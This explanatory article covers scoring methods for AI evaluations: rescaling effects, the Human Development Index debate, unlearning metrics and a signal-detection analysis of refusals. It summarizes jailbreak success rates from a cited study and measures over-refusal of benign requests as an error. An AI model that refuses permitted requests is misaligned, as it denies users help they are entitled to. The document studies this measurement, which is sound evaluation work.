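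Mazziotta and Pareto recommend reversing the direction of the penalty when higher values are worse. Two options are the quadratic mean (the power mean with *r* = 2), which gives 32 for A and 25 for C, and the maximum, which gives 45 for A and 25 for C. Converting failure rates to success rates before combining them is usually simpler.

A geometric mean does not work for components with a target, because their signed deviations can be negative. An analyst can instead drop the signs and combine the sizes of the deviations. Suppose one model misses its two targets by +10 and −10, and another by +20 and 0. The mean size is 10 for both. The quadratic mean is 10 for the first model and 14.1 for the second, so it penalizes a single large miss more than two moderate ones. The signed deviations should still appear next to the score.

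### Rescaling can change the ranking

Components in different units need a common scale before an analyst can average them. A common method is min-max rescaling:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Rescaling often sets 0 and 100 at the lowest and highest scores among the models being compared, so each model's result depends on which others are in the pool. In a pool of A, B and C, model A's scores of 95 and 55 become 100 and 0, B's become 0 and 100, and C's become 50 and 50. The geometric mean is then 0 for A and B and 50 for C. Rescaling widens the gap between C and the other two from 2.7 points to 50 without any change in the models.

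Adding a model can even change how the others rank. Suppose we add model D, which refuses 15% of harmful requests and answers 95% of benign ones. Scores now span 80 points on harmful requests and 40 on benign ones, so after rescaling, a point on benign requests counts twice as much as a point on harmful ones. With an arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores, B gets 75, C gets 62.5 and A gets 50. Adding a very unsafe model has therefore moved B into first place, even though B carries out 45% of harmful requests.

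A recent study shows several of these effects together. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, tested twelve language models with harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An appendix combines four components with a geometric mean, after min-max rescaling within the twelve models:

- the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed
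- the share of replies that are neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the increase in successful attacks when a jailbreak replaces the plain request
- the gap in success rates between cybercrime requests and requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100 because it is the best of the twelve models on every component, yet 9.4% of jailbreak attempts against it succeed. Qwen2.5-0.5B has the highest jailbreak success rate, 70.8%, so its score on that component is 0, which makes its total 0. Llama-3.2-1B, at 65.6%, has a total of about 20. Removing Qwen2.5-0.5B from the pool would leave Llama-3.2-1B with the highest rate and drop its total to 0.

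The attack success rate (ASR) and the increase also overlap, with a correlation of 0.996, and Pal acknowledges that the composite "counts ASR twice". The gap between categories can favor a model that is more vulnerable in both. Phi-3.5-mini fails on 30.4% of cybercrime requests and 27.3% of weapons-related ones, a gap of 3.1 points. Llama-3.1-70B fails less often on both, at 21.4% and 10.2%, but has a larger gap of 11.2 points. Pal presents the composite only as a description of each model's profile, not as a calibrated measure.

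The OECD handbook notes that indicators already in the same unit may need no rescaling. Rescaling can obscure what a percentage means. When components do need rescaling, using fixed endpoints chosen in advance keeps old scores from changing when new models are added.

A geometric mean offers some protection against changes of units. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge list this robustness among its advantages in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*. Suppose an analyst enters refusals of harmful requests as fractions, such as 0.95, and answers to benign requests as percentages. Compared with using percentages for both, this shrinks every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In an arithmetic mean, the benign component would dominate. Min-max rescaling can still change the geometric mean's ranking, because it subtracts the lowest score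 as well as changing the unit.

### A change of rule in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person. In 2010 the UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

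The change drew criticism within weeks. William Easterly and Laura Freschi complained in *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a post on the Aid Watch blog, that the new method made Africa look worse. They drew on work by Martin Ravallion, a World Bank economist who had calculated the rates of exchange in the new formula.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The answer was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have increased the country's score. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the value the index placed on a year of life in 161 of the 169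 countries.

The geometric mean produces such rates because a component near zero has a very large effect on the total. Zimbabwe's income score was so low that a tiny increase in income could offset a large loss in health. Ravallion found that rescaling the components with different endpoints would have made the results less sensitive to the new rule.

Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP that the method should be judged on whether it was sound, not on whether it made a particular region look better or worse. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez also argued that the monetary values were irrelevant to the index and incorrect to calculate. Ravallion answered that UNDP had changed the formula because it objected to the old rates of exchange between components, so it could not dismiss the new ones as irrelevant.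 He agreed that full compensation had been a flaw, but preferred the Chakravarty index, which also limits compensation.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible rates of exchange but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds that the methods rank countries in mostly the same way. A formula can therefore produce a plausible ranking and still raise scores for the wrong changes.

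A safety score can have the same problem. Suppose a strict model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 10% of benign ones. Its geometric mean is √(99 × 10), or 31.5. The developer then loosens the model so that it refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 11% of benign ones. The geometric mean, √(90 × 11), is still 31.5, although harmful compliance has risen from 1% to 10% and benign answers have risen by only one percentage point. The arithmetic mean would have fallen from 54.5 to 50.5.

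Before adopting a rule, a team can calculate how many points on one component offset a one-point loss on another for its strictest, most permissive and most typical models. If it would reject any of those trade-offs in practice, it should change the rule or the weights.

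## Scoring unlearning in both directions

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. A company might use it when a customer invokes the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, or when the company finds mislabeled or copyrighted material in its training data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data.

The surest method is to train a model from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers treat this retrained reference model as the target, but training it is slow. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) needed 229 minutes to retrain an image classifier on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 small images in 200 classes) with a tenth of the images removed. Their unlearning method, also called LoTUS, took 13 minutes. Fast methods like this only approximate the reference model, so researchers have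 to measure how close they come.

### Why forgetting can go too far

A model that has forgotten a photo of a cat should still recognize cats. In *FALW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retrained a classifier without 30% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. When they drew the forget set evenly from all classes, the retrained model correctly classified 59.1% of the forgotten images, 59.7% of the test images and almost 100% of the retain set, the images it was still trained on. Its accuracy on the forgotten images was therefore about the same as on other images it had never seen.

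An unlearned model that scores above 59.1% is under-forgetting, because it still has information it should have lost. One that scores below 59.1% is over-forgetting, and has lost general knowledge along with the chosen images. Over-forgetting can also harm privacy. If a model confidently labels a forgotten image of a cat as an airplane, the image stands out, which helps an attacker work out what someone asked to remove.

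Some unlearning methods have no natural stopping point. Random labeling, for example, trains the model to give wrong labels to the forget set. Yu and colleagues show that each training step lowers the correct label's score in proportion to that label's current probability. The score therefore stops falling only when the probability reaches zero, well below the reference model's level. Most methods also train on the retain set to counteract this, but that doesn't guarantee that they stop at the reference model's level.

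### How the Average Gap works

The Average Gap is a common composite score for unlearning in image classifiers. It has four components:

- **Forget-set accuracy:** the share of forgotten images that the model classifies correctly.
- **Retain-set accuracy:** the same share for the training images that should stay.
- **Test accuracy:** the same share for images that neither model saw in training.
- **Membership-inference result:** the outcome of a test that guesses whether an example was in the training data.

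An analyst subtracts the reference model's result from the unlearned model's on each component, drops the signs and averages the four gaps:

Average Gap = (|forget gap| + |retain gap| + |test gap| + |membership gap|) / 4

The table applies this to SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most sensitive to the forget set. The figures come from the CIFAR-100 experiment above.

| | Retrained | SalUn | Signed deviation | Absolute gap |
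|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy | 59.1 | 56.9 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| Retain-set accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Test accuracy | 59.7 | 60.6 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Membership inference | 40.9 | 44.1 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mean | | | +0.5 | 1.6 |

The Average Gap drops the signs so that the four components cannot cancel each other. The signed mean of 0.5 makes SalUn look about three times closer to the reference than the Average Gap does. Measuring distance from a reference also avoids mistakes about which direction of a score means more forgetting. A higher membership figure goes with more forgetting in *FALW* and less in *LoTUS*, but a 3-point gap is the same distance from the reference on either scale.

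The Average Gap still allows compensation. Gaps of 8, 0, 0 and 0 average 2, and so do gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 2. Something similar happened when Spartalis and colleagues tested nine methods on MUFAC, a dataset of faces, with a type of classifier called a Vision Transformer. Five methods tied for first place with an Average Gap of 2 points. Three of them had these signed deviations:

| | Membership | Forget | Retain | Test | Average Gap |
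|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | −5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| SSD | +2 | +2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| LoTUS | +2 | +6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

LoTUS keeps too much information about the forgotten faces but does no measurable harm elsewhere. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, loses accuracy on faces it should have kept. A hospital worried about a privacy complaint would therefore choose SSD, while a developer worried about product quality would choose LoTUS.

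*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) uses four accuracies and no membership test. Instead of averaging the gaps, it subtracts each one from 1 and multiplies the results. One large gap therefore lowers the score more than several smaller gaps with the same average. One gap of 80 points gives 0.20 and four gaps of 20 give 0.41, although both average 20. When the gaps are small, the product barely separates models with the same average. The 8, 0, 0, 0 model scores 0.920 and the 2, 2, 2, 2 model scores 0.922. The product doesn't record direction either.

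Direction matters most for test accuracy, where a result above the reference could be good or bad. A model may do better on new images because it still benefits from the data it was supposed to forget. Yu and colleagues used a tenth of CIFAR-100 as the forget set and tried plain fine-tuning, which only continues training on the retain set. Test accuracy was 6.1 points above the reference, but forget-set accuracy was 31.4 points above it, so the model had forgotten very little. High test accuracy would be much less worrying if forget-set accuracy were close to the reference. The Average Gap counts test accuracy above the reference as the same kind of error in both cases.

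The membership test can also duplicate forget-set accuracy. For the retrained models in *FALW*, the two figures add up to 100 in every setting, apart from rounding. The same is true of most of the older unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, for instance, has a forget-set accuracy of 86.97% and a membership result of 13.03%, and both are 61.33 points from the reference. In these cases the membership result adds no information, and forgetting makes up half of the Average Gap instead of a quarter. A correlation table should reveal this double counting before the components are averaged.

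### Opposite errors inside the forget set

Taking the absolute value of a component does not reveal opposite errors that have already cancelled within it. Suppose the forget set contains two groups of equal size, and the reference model scores 50% on each. An unlearned model that scores 80% on the first group and 20% on the second also scores 50% overall. Its forget gap is zero, although it under-forgets the first group by 30 points and over-forgets the second by 30.

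Yu and colleagues found a milder version of this on CIFAR-100. They argue that real deletion requests are uneven, since one person's shopping history falls mostly into a few categories, but that researchers usually test unlearning on random samples that cover all classes about equally. They built forget sets in which the *k*th most common class contributes images in proportion to 1/*k*^*γ*. A *γ* of 0 gives an even forget set, and higher values concentrate it in a few "head" classes, with only a few images from each "tail" class.

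As the forget set became more uneven, SalUn went from over-forgetting to under-forgetting overall. Its forget-set accuracy was 1.9 points below the reference at a *γ* of 0.5 and 2.5 points above it at a *γ* of 1. The overall gap passes through zero somewhere between those values, and forgetting would appear perfect to an evaluator who tested there. The Average Gap doesn't show this change. It is 1.19 at a *γ* of 0.5, where SalUn over-forgets, and 1.22 at a *γ* of 1.5, where it under-forgets.

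The researchers' own method, FaLW, uses the sign of each error during unlearning. For each forgotten image, it compares the probability *p* that the model gives the correct label with the probabilities it gives to unseen images of the same class. If those have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the deviation is *z* = (*p* − *μ*)/*σ*. In its basic form, the method multiplies the image's forgetting loss by

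*w* = 1 + sign(*z*) × tanh(|*z*|)

Tanh rises toward 1 as its input grows from 0. An image one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.76, which strengthens the forgetting. An image one standard deviation below gets 0.24, which nearly stops it. A balance factor also makes the weights react more strongly for tail classes. The method needs a separate set of unseen images, which a team may not have.

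The next table gives FaLW's signed deviations from the reference in forget-set accuracy at a *γ* of 1.5.

| | Without balance factor | With balance factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whole forget set | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Head classes | +0.51 | +0.69 |
| Middle classes | −9.98 | −8.04 |
| Tail classes | −12.19 | −9.46 |

With the balance factor, the model is 0.20 points from the reference overall but 9.46 points below it on the tail classes. The published figures imply that head classes make up about 95% of this forget set, and that head classes add roughly 0.65 points to the overall deviation while the other classes subtract 0.45. The overall gap is small partly because these errors offset each other and partly because few images belong to the classes with large errors.

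The balance factor reduces the tail error by 2.7 points but raises the overall gap from 0.18 to 0.20, so someone choosing a method by the overall gap would reject it. The average absolute gap across the three groups falls from 7.6 to 6.1 with the balance factor, so someone using a score that counts groups equally would choose the better version.

The summary of findings, the appendix and the signs of the results in *FALW* all indicate that the model under-forgets head classes and over-forgets tail classes. In one sentence, however, *FALW* describes the model as under-forgetting the middle and tail classes.

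Part of this pattern probably comes from the reference model. Its forget-set accuracy is 59.1% when the forget set is even but only 4.4% at a *γ* of 1.5, presumably because so few images of the head classes remain to learn from. An unlearned model can't score much below a target near zero, so any large miss on head classes must be on the high side. The reference model still has most of the tail-class images to learn from, so an unlearned model has far more room to score below it on those classes. The tail figures are also based on few images and reported without margins of error, so the direction of the miss is more certain than its size.

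### Opposite errors across repeated runs

Researchers usually repeat an experiment with different random forget sets and average the results. If they subtract the reference after averaging, errors in different runs can cancel.

This seems to have happened to the Bad Teacher method in *LoTUS*. Its membership result for a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-100 has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.58 over three runs. Each result lies between 0 and 1, so one run must have scored about 1 and the other two about 0. The reference is 0.49, so every run missed it by about 0.5. The published gap is calculated from the mean, so it is only 0.16 (0.49 − 0.33), the second smallest of the nine methods.

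Taking the absolute gap in each run and then averaging gives about 0.50. That change alone would raise Bad Teacher's Average Gap from 0.37 to 0.45 and make it the worst of the nine instead of the second worst. Analysts should therefore calculate the gap for each run, and for each group if there are any, before averaging.

### Can a large forget-set gap be harmless?

LoTUS often has a higher forget-set accuracy than the reference model. Spartalis and colleagues argue that this happens because the model stays generally useful even on the forgotten images, not because it unlearned poorly. They warn that the Average Gap can therefore be misleading.

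As evidence, the LoTUS paper uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to every label for an image, not just the top one. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If *p* and *q* are the two models' sets of probabilities and *m* is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half the Kullback-Leibler divergence from *p* to *m* plus half the one from *q* to *m*. A value of zero means the models agree exactly. LoTUS has the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence, or ties for the lowest, in nearly all the published comparisons.

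The divergence improves on accuracy by comparing the models on each image before averaging, so the model with 80% and 20% on two groups could not get a perfect score. But it has no sign, and a low value does not prove that a model forgot.

The results for ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet put the argument to a hard test:

| | Retrained | LoTUS | SSD | Random labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
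| Retain-set accuracy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Test accuracy | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Membership inference | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Divergence (× 10,000) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.71 |

(The paper prints 0.89 for the retrained model's test accuracy, but all its published gaps imply 0.59.)

LoTUS classifies 91% of the forgotten images correctly but only 55% of the test images, so general usefulness doesn't explain its high forget-set accuracy. The reference model scores almost the same on both. LoTUS's accuracy on the forgotten images is much closer to its 93% on the retain set, and the membership test also indicates that the model retains too much information about them. LoTUS also misses its design goal of matching forget-set accuracy to the original model's accuracy on unseen images.

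The argument still fails when divergence is taken into account. After SSD, the model correctly classifies every image it was supposed to forget, which is a near-total failure to unlearn, yet SSD has the second-lowest divergence of the nine methods. Random labeling has a much higher divergence because it damaged the model in other ways.

The warning about accuracy is sound in the opposite case, because a small forget gap can be a side effect of a model getting worse at everything. Random labeling comes within 2 points of the reference on forget-set accuracy, closer than any other method, but loses 27 points on the retain set and 18 on the test set.

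The defense is more plausible for the Vision Transformer on the same dataset, because LoTUS matches the reference exactly on the membership test (0.76) and exceeds it by only 6 points on forget-set accuracy. But its forget-set accuracy equals its accuracy on the retain set (96%), not the test set (90%). Readers can make these comparisons only if the paper reports the component scores.

### When nobody can retrain

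For large models, the reference often doesn't exist. Spartalis and colleagues propose a substitute measure that compares the unlearned model's answers on the forget set with the original model's answers on unseen data. Across ten benchmarks, this measure's correlation with the ordinary divergence averaged 0.92.

The substitute averages the predicted probabilities within each class before comparing them, so opposite errors can cancel out again. If a model is overconfident on half the forgotten cats and underconfident on the other half, the average for cats can look right.

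The researchers unlearned 5,000 images from a model trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million. The model scored 1.22 on this measure before any unlearning, and LoTUS lowered the score to 1.11. The eight other methods scored between 1.23 and 3.16, which ranges from slightly worse to much worse than doing nothing. LoTUS also reduced the membership result from 0.71 to 0.61, but without a reference nobody can tell whether 0.61 is too high, too low or right.

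Unseen data are a good stand-in for the reference only if the retain set still covers every class well. In the even CIFAR-100 experiment, the retrained model scored about the same on the forget set and the test set. At a *γ* of 1.5, it scored 4.4% on the forget set and 48.1% on the test set. A team that used test accuracy as its target in that case would have aimed about 44 points too high and left a lot of information in the model.

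### Scores for language models

Developers of language models seldom have a retrained reference, so many scores reward forgetting without any upper limit. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) used another language model as a judge to calculate two rates. The forget rate is the share of forget-set questions whose answers no longer contain the true fact, and the retain rate is the share of retain-set questions whose answers still do. The paper combines them into a linear score, forget rate + retain rate − 100, and also takes their geometric and harmonic means.

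The team first taught facts to Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, by training an adapter (extra weights attached to the model). They then tried five methods of removing half of the facts. The three scores below are calculated from the published average rates.

| Method | Forget rate | Retain rate | Linear | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.4 | 53.2 | 10.6 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
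| Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 33.8 | 69.8 | 3.6 | 48.6 | 45.5 |
| Adapter negation | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.4 | 35.2 | 12.6 | 52.2 | 48.4 |
| MAAT | 77.4 | 71.6 | 49.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and adapter negation subtracts the adapter's weights. MAAT combines several such steps and finishes by repairing the model on the retain set.

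The linear score is near zero for two opposite failures. A model that forgets nothing scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and one that forgets everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. Adapter negation is almost exactly the second case. The geometric and harmonic scores are also zero for both failures, so they don't distinguish between them either. Fine-tuning scores higher than gradient ascent on the linear score but lower on the other two.

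(The paper's appendix calls adapter negation's linear score on this model "moderately positive" and says that the scores for gradient ascent with a penalty are negative. The published averages give 0.2 and 3.6.)

A high forget rate can include several kinds of bad answer. One test question was about why a radio station had played a certain kind of music in the 1990s. After adapter negation, the model answered with garbled medical terms. The fine-tuned model said it had no specific information, and MAAT's model gave a fluent but different reason. None of these answers contains the true fact, so the rule counts all three as successful forgetting. A model that had never seen the fact might well have declined to answer, but declining scores no higher than the other answers.

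High retention can likewise be a sign of failed unlearning. Gradient ascent with a penalty kept 93% of the facts behind "why" questions in the retain set, the best result of the five methods, but removed only 22% of the "why" facts it was supposed to remove. Yagnik and colleagues point out that its retention is high because it changed so little.

They chose "why" questions because standard tests contain hardly any. These questions make up 1.2% of TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors, and 0.5% of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. A method that failed on every "why" question in TOFU would lose at most 1.2 points overall. Their own test, 5WBENCH, has equal numbers of who, what, when, where and why questions.

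An average can hide differences between question types even when each type has the same number of questions. MAAT and fine-tuning both have an overall forget rate of 77.4%, but MAAT removes 63% of the "why" facts and fine-tuning removes 72%. With 100 questions of each type, that 9-point difference could be chance. MAAT also retains 65% of the "why" facts that should stay, compared with 42% for fine-tuning, which is a stronger reason to prefer MAAT than the 9-point difference is to prefer fine-tuning.

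### Subtracting damage from forgetting

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, subtract retain damage from forgetting. They measure both as percentage changes from the original model. Forgetting is the reduction in a judge's score on the forget set, using the worst result over several rewordings of each question, with and without related examples in the prompt. Damage is the loss in the judge's score on the retain set. The net score is

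max(0, forgetting − damage)

This is nearly the same as MAAT's linear score, because forget rate + retain rate − 100 equals forget rate − (100 − retain rate). In both, one point of forgetting offsets one point of damage. The table shows five methods on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate comes from a separate test in which a judge compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's. A win rate of 50 means equal quality.

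| Method | Forgetting | Damage | Net score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 48.5 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 11.0 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 58.0 |

DPO and NPO have similar net scores, although DPO does three times as much damage. JensUn has the second-highest net score in the table, but its win rate is only 11 and its answers became very repetitive. A buyer who looked only at the net score would rank JensUn above RMU, which makes the model forget less but leaves its general quality intact.

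The damage to JensUn barely shows in the retain score because the retain set covers a narrow range of facts. A model can answer most of the retain questions correctly and still have become a poor assistant. Unlearning papers therefore need at least one test of general quality outside the forget and retain sets. Yüce and colleagues include three and mark in red any result that falls below a fixed limit.

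Each component of a composite score needs its own rule for whether deviations count as failures in one direction or both. For the win rate, an earlier protocol treats any departure from 50 as undesirable. Yüce and colleagues otherwise follow that protocol, but they count only results below 50 as damage, because a higher win rate may be a real improvement or noise in the judging. This one-sided rule is reasonable for general quality, but it would be wrong for a membership test, where a result far from the reference on either side can reveal the forgotten data.

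The floor at zero hides another failure. On RWKU, a benchmark about real people, DPO caused 12.3 points of forgetting and 17.0 of damage in a different model, Phi-3-Mini. The difference is −4.7, but the published score is 0.0, the same as for the original model. Without the floor, a reader could see that DPO was worse than doing nothing.

Measures of forgetting that take little compute can also exaggerate it. One of these, extraction strength, checks how much of an answer the model can complete word for word, so a single wrong word at the end reduces the score to zero even if the model has given the rest of the answer. On a smaller Llama model, ATWU and a method called FUNDIAL were nearly equal on the difference between retain-set and forget-set extraction (0.717 and 0.712). When a judge scored answers to reworded questions, their net scores were 78.1 and 35.4. Each final result in the paper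 comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between these two net scores is large.

Averages over the retain set can also hide local damage. In the MAAT study, gradient ascent on Gemma 3-4B had an average retain rate of 51%, but the rate was 70% on "why" questions and 24% on "when" questions. Part of that difference may have existed before unlearning, since "when" questions had the lowest retain rate, or tied for it, under all five methods. The paper doesn't give the original model's rate for each type of question, which a reader needs to separate damage from an existing weakness.

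### Matching answers, different models

A model can match the reference on every accuracy measure and still contain information it was meant to forget. Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from a classifier trained on ImageNet and compared the models' internal representations, the numbers that a network computes before it chooses a label. Some unlearning methods came close to the reference on accuracy, but every unlearned model's representations were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. The methods also ranked differently on accuracy than on representational similarity. One explanation is that a method can change the last layer, which picks the label, and leave most of the earlier layers unchanged.

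Another way to look for leftover information is to measure how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train the unlearned model on the forget set and record at each step how far its error is above the lowest achievable error. The delay is the sum of these excess errors, and they design their unlearning method to maximize it.

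However, a larger delay is not always better, because over-forgetting can also increase it. Suppose one model has excess errors of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 over successive steps, which add up to 100. Another has 90, 20, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 110. The second model relearns everything in two steps instead of four, but it scores higher because its initial error is much larger. Subtracting the retrained model's delay would give a signed deviation with a target of zero, and reporting the error at each step would show which model relearns faster.

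### The smallest table worth printing

Most of these failures can appear in one small table in an unlearning paper. The example below uses FaLW's published results on CIFAR-100 with *γ* = 1.5, where its Average Gap is 0.85.

| | Retrained | Unlearned | Signed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set accuracy | 4.43 | 4.64 | +0.21 |
| Head classes | not published | not published | +0.69 |
| Middle classes | not published | not published | −8.04 |
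| Tail classes | not published | not published | −9.46 |
| Retain-set accuracy | 99.95 | 99.87 | −0.08 |
| Test accuracy | 48.13 | 50.47 | +2.34 |
| Membership inference | 95.57 | 96.36 | +0.79 |

The table should give the range of each deviation over repeated runs and the number of examples in each group. For a language model, it also needs a row for general answer quality, such as the win rate against the original model.

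If nobody can train a reference model, the original model can go in the first column. The last column then shows how much unlearning changed the model, but not whether the change was too small or too large. That column should be headed "change from original" so that nobody reads it as a distance from the target.

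## Scoring refusals and helpfulness together

Unlearning is hard to score without a retrained reference model. Refusals are easier, because every test request has a correct response. Two rates summarize the results:

- ***H*:** the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The remainder is harmful compliance.
- ***F*:** the share of benign requests that the model refuses, which is the over-refusal rate.

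Averaging *H* with 1 − *F* gives 75% for models A, B and C. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, uses the same two rates to estimate how well a model tells harmful requests from benign ones and, separately, how readily it refuses.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory treats a model as if it scored each request for apparent harmfulness and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. The scores of harmful and benign requests form two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The formulas are

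*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.64 and *z*(45%) is −0.13. Model A therefore has a *d′* of 1.64 + 0.13 = 1.77.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (*H*) | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Benign requests refused (*F*) | 45% | 5% | 25% |
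| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.76 | +0.76 | 0 |

A model with a *d′* of 0 refuses harmful and benign requests equally often, and a higher *d′* means that it separates them better. A negative *c* means a low threshold, so the model leans toward refusing. A and B separate the requests equally well but lean in opposite directions. C leans neither way but separates them less well.

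If A or B moved its threshold to the midpoint, it would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 19% of benign ones, which is better than C on both measures. In this theory, C's results therefore match what an operator would get by sending each request to A or B at random, rather than by setting a threshold halfway between theirs.

The sign of *c* depends on which response counts as a "yes". On a refusal test, refusing counts as the "yes", so a cautious model has a negative *c*. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* studies when models should act and counts acting as the "yes", so a cautious model has a positive *c* there.

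### What each developer would change

A's developer should raise the refusal threshold, and B's should lower it. C's developer has to improve the model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, because moving the threshold would only reduce one type of error by increasing the other. To refuse 95% of harmful requests, as A does, C would have to refuse 62% of benign ones, while A refuses 45%.

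One easy way to move a threshold is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. Some prompts told the model to prioritize answering, some to prioritize refusing, and others to ask for clarification or rely on evidence.

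The average *c* was 0.55 with answer-first prompts and 0.30 with refuse-first prompts, and all 13 models had a lower *c* with refuse-first prompts. The effect on *d′* was smaller and less consistent: *d′* averaged 2.46 with answer-first prompts and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence. More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse, without reliably improving *d′*.

For a model with the study's average *d′* of about 2.4, switching from an answer-first to a refuse-first prompt would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and of benign ones from 4% to 7%. Changing the prompt could therefore help A or B, but probably not enough. The average shift of 0.25 would move A's threshold a third of the way to the midpoint, leaving A refusing 92% of harmful requests and 35% of benign ones. Its developer would probably have to retrain the model as well.

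Differences between models were much larger, with *d′* ranging from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different base model may therefore help C's developer more than a better prompt. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open-weight models on 850 requests and the three proprietary ones, including Gemini, on only 28 to 30, so comparisons between the two groups are weak.

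### What the theory assumes

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, *d′* changes when the threshold moves, even though the model is no better or worse at telling requests apart. Suppose the standard deviation of the harmful requests' scores is 1.5 times that of the benign requests' scores, and the two averages are 2 benign standard deviations apart. At a strict setting that refuses half of benign requests, *d′* is 1.33. At a permissive setting that refuses 7% of benign requests, *d′* is 1.83. That difference is larger than the one between A and C, so a developer should test each model at several thresholds before deciding which is better at telling requests apart.

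Sensitivity also depends on the requests in the test. Almost any model gets a high *d′* when the requests are either obviously harmful or obviously harmless, so *d′* scores are comparable only between models tested on the same requests.

Rates of 100% and 0% need a correction because *z* is infinite for both. Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which tests whether models can predict their own refusals, does the same. With this correction, the highest possible *d′* depends on the number of requests. A model with no errors on 500 harmful and 500 benign requests gets 6.2, while one with no errors on 8 harmful and 20 benign requests gets 3.6.

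Short tests also make *d′* uncertain. With 500 requests of each kind, the gap of 0.42 between A and C is about three times its standard error, but with 50 of each it would be smaller than its standard error.

Finally, the theory allows only two responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so a model that meets a harmful request with a clarifying question gets the same mark as one that carries it out. Roughly a third of all responses in the study were clarifying questions. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses, and its final labels matched a human rater's on 69% of the 105 responses checked. Most disagreements involved safe alternatives.

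### How often each error happens in use

Safety tests often contain similar numbers of harmful and benign requests, but real traffic is mostly benign. Suppose each model receives one million requests, of which 1% are harmful.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests carried out | 500 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Benign requests refused | 445,500 | 49,500 | 247,500 |
| Total errors | 446,000 | 54,000 | 250,000 |
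| Share of refusals that were correct | 2% | 10% | 3% |

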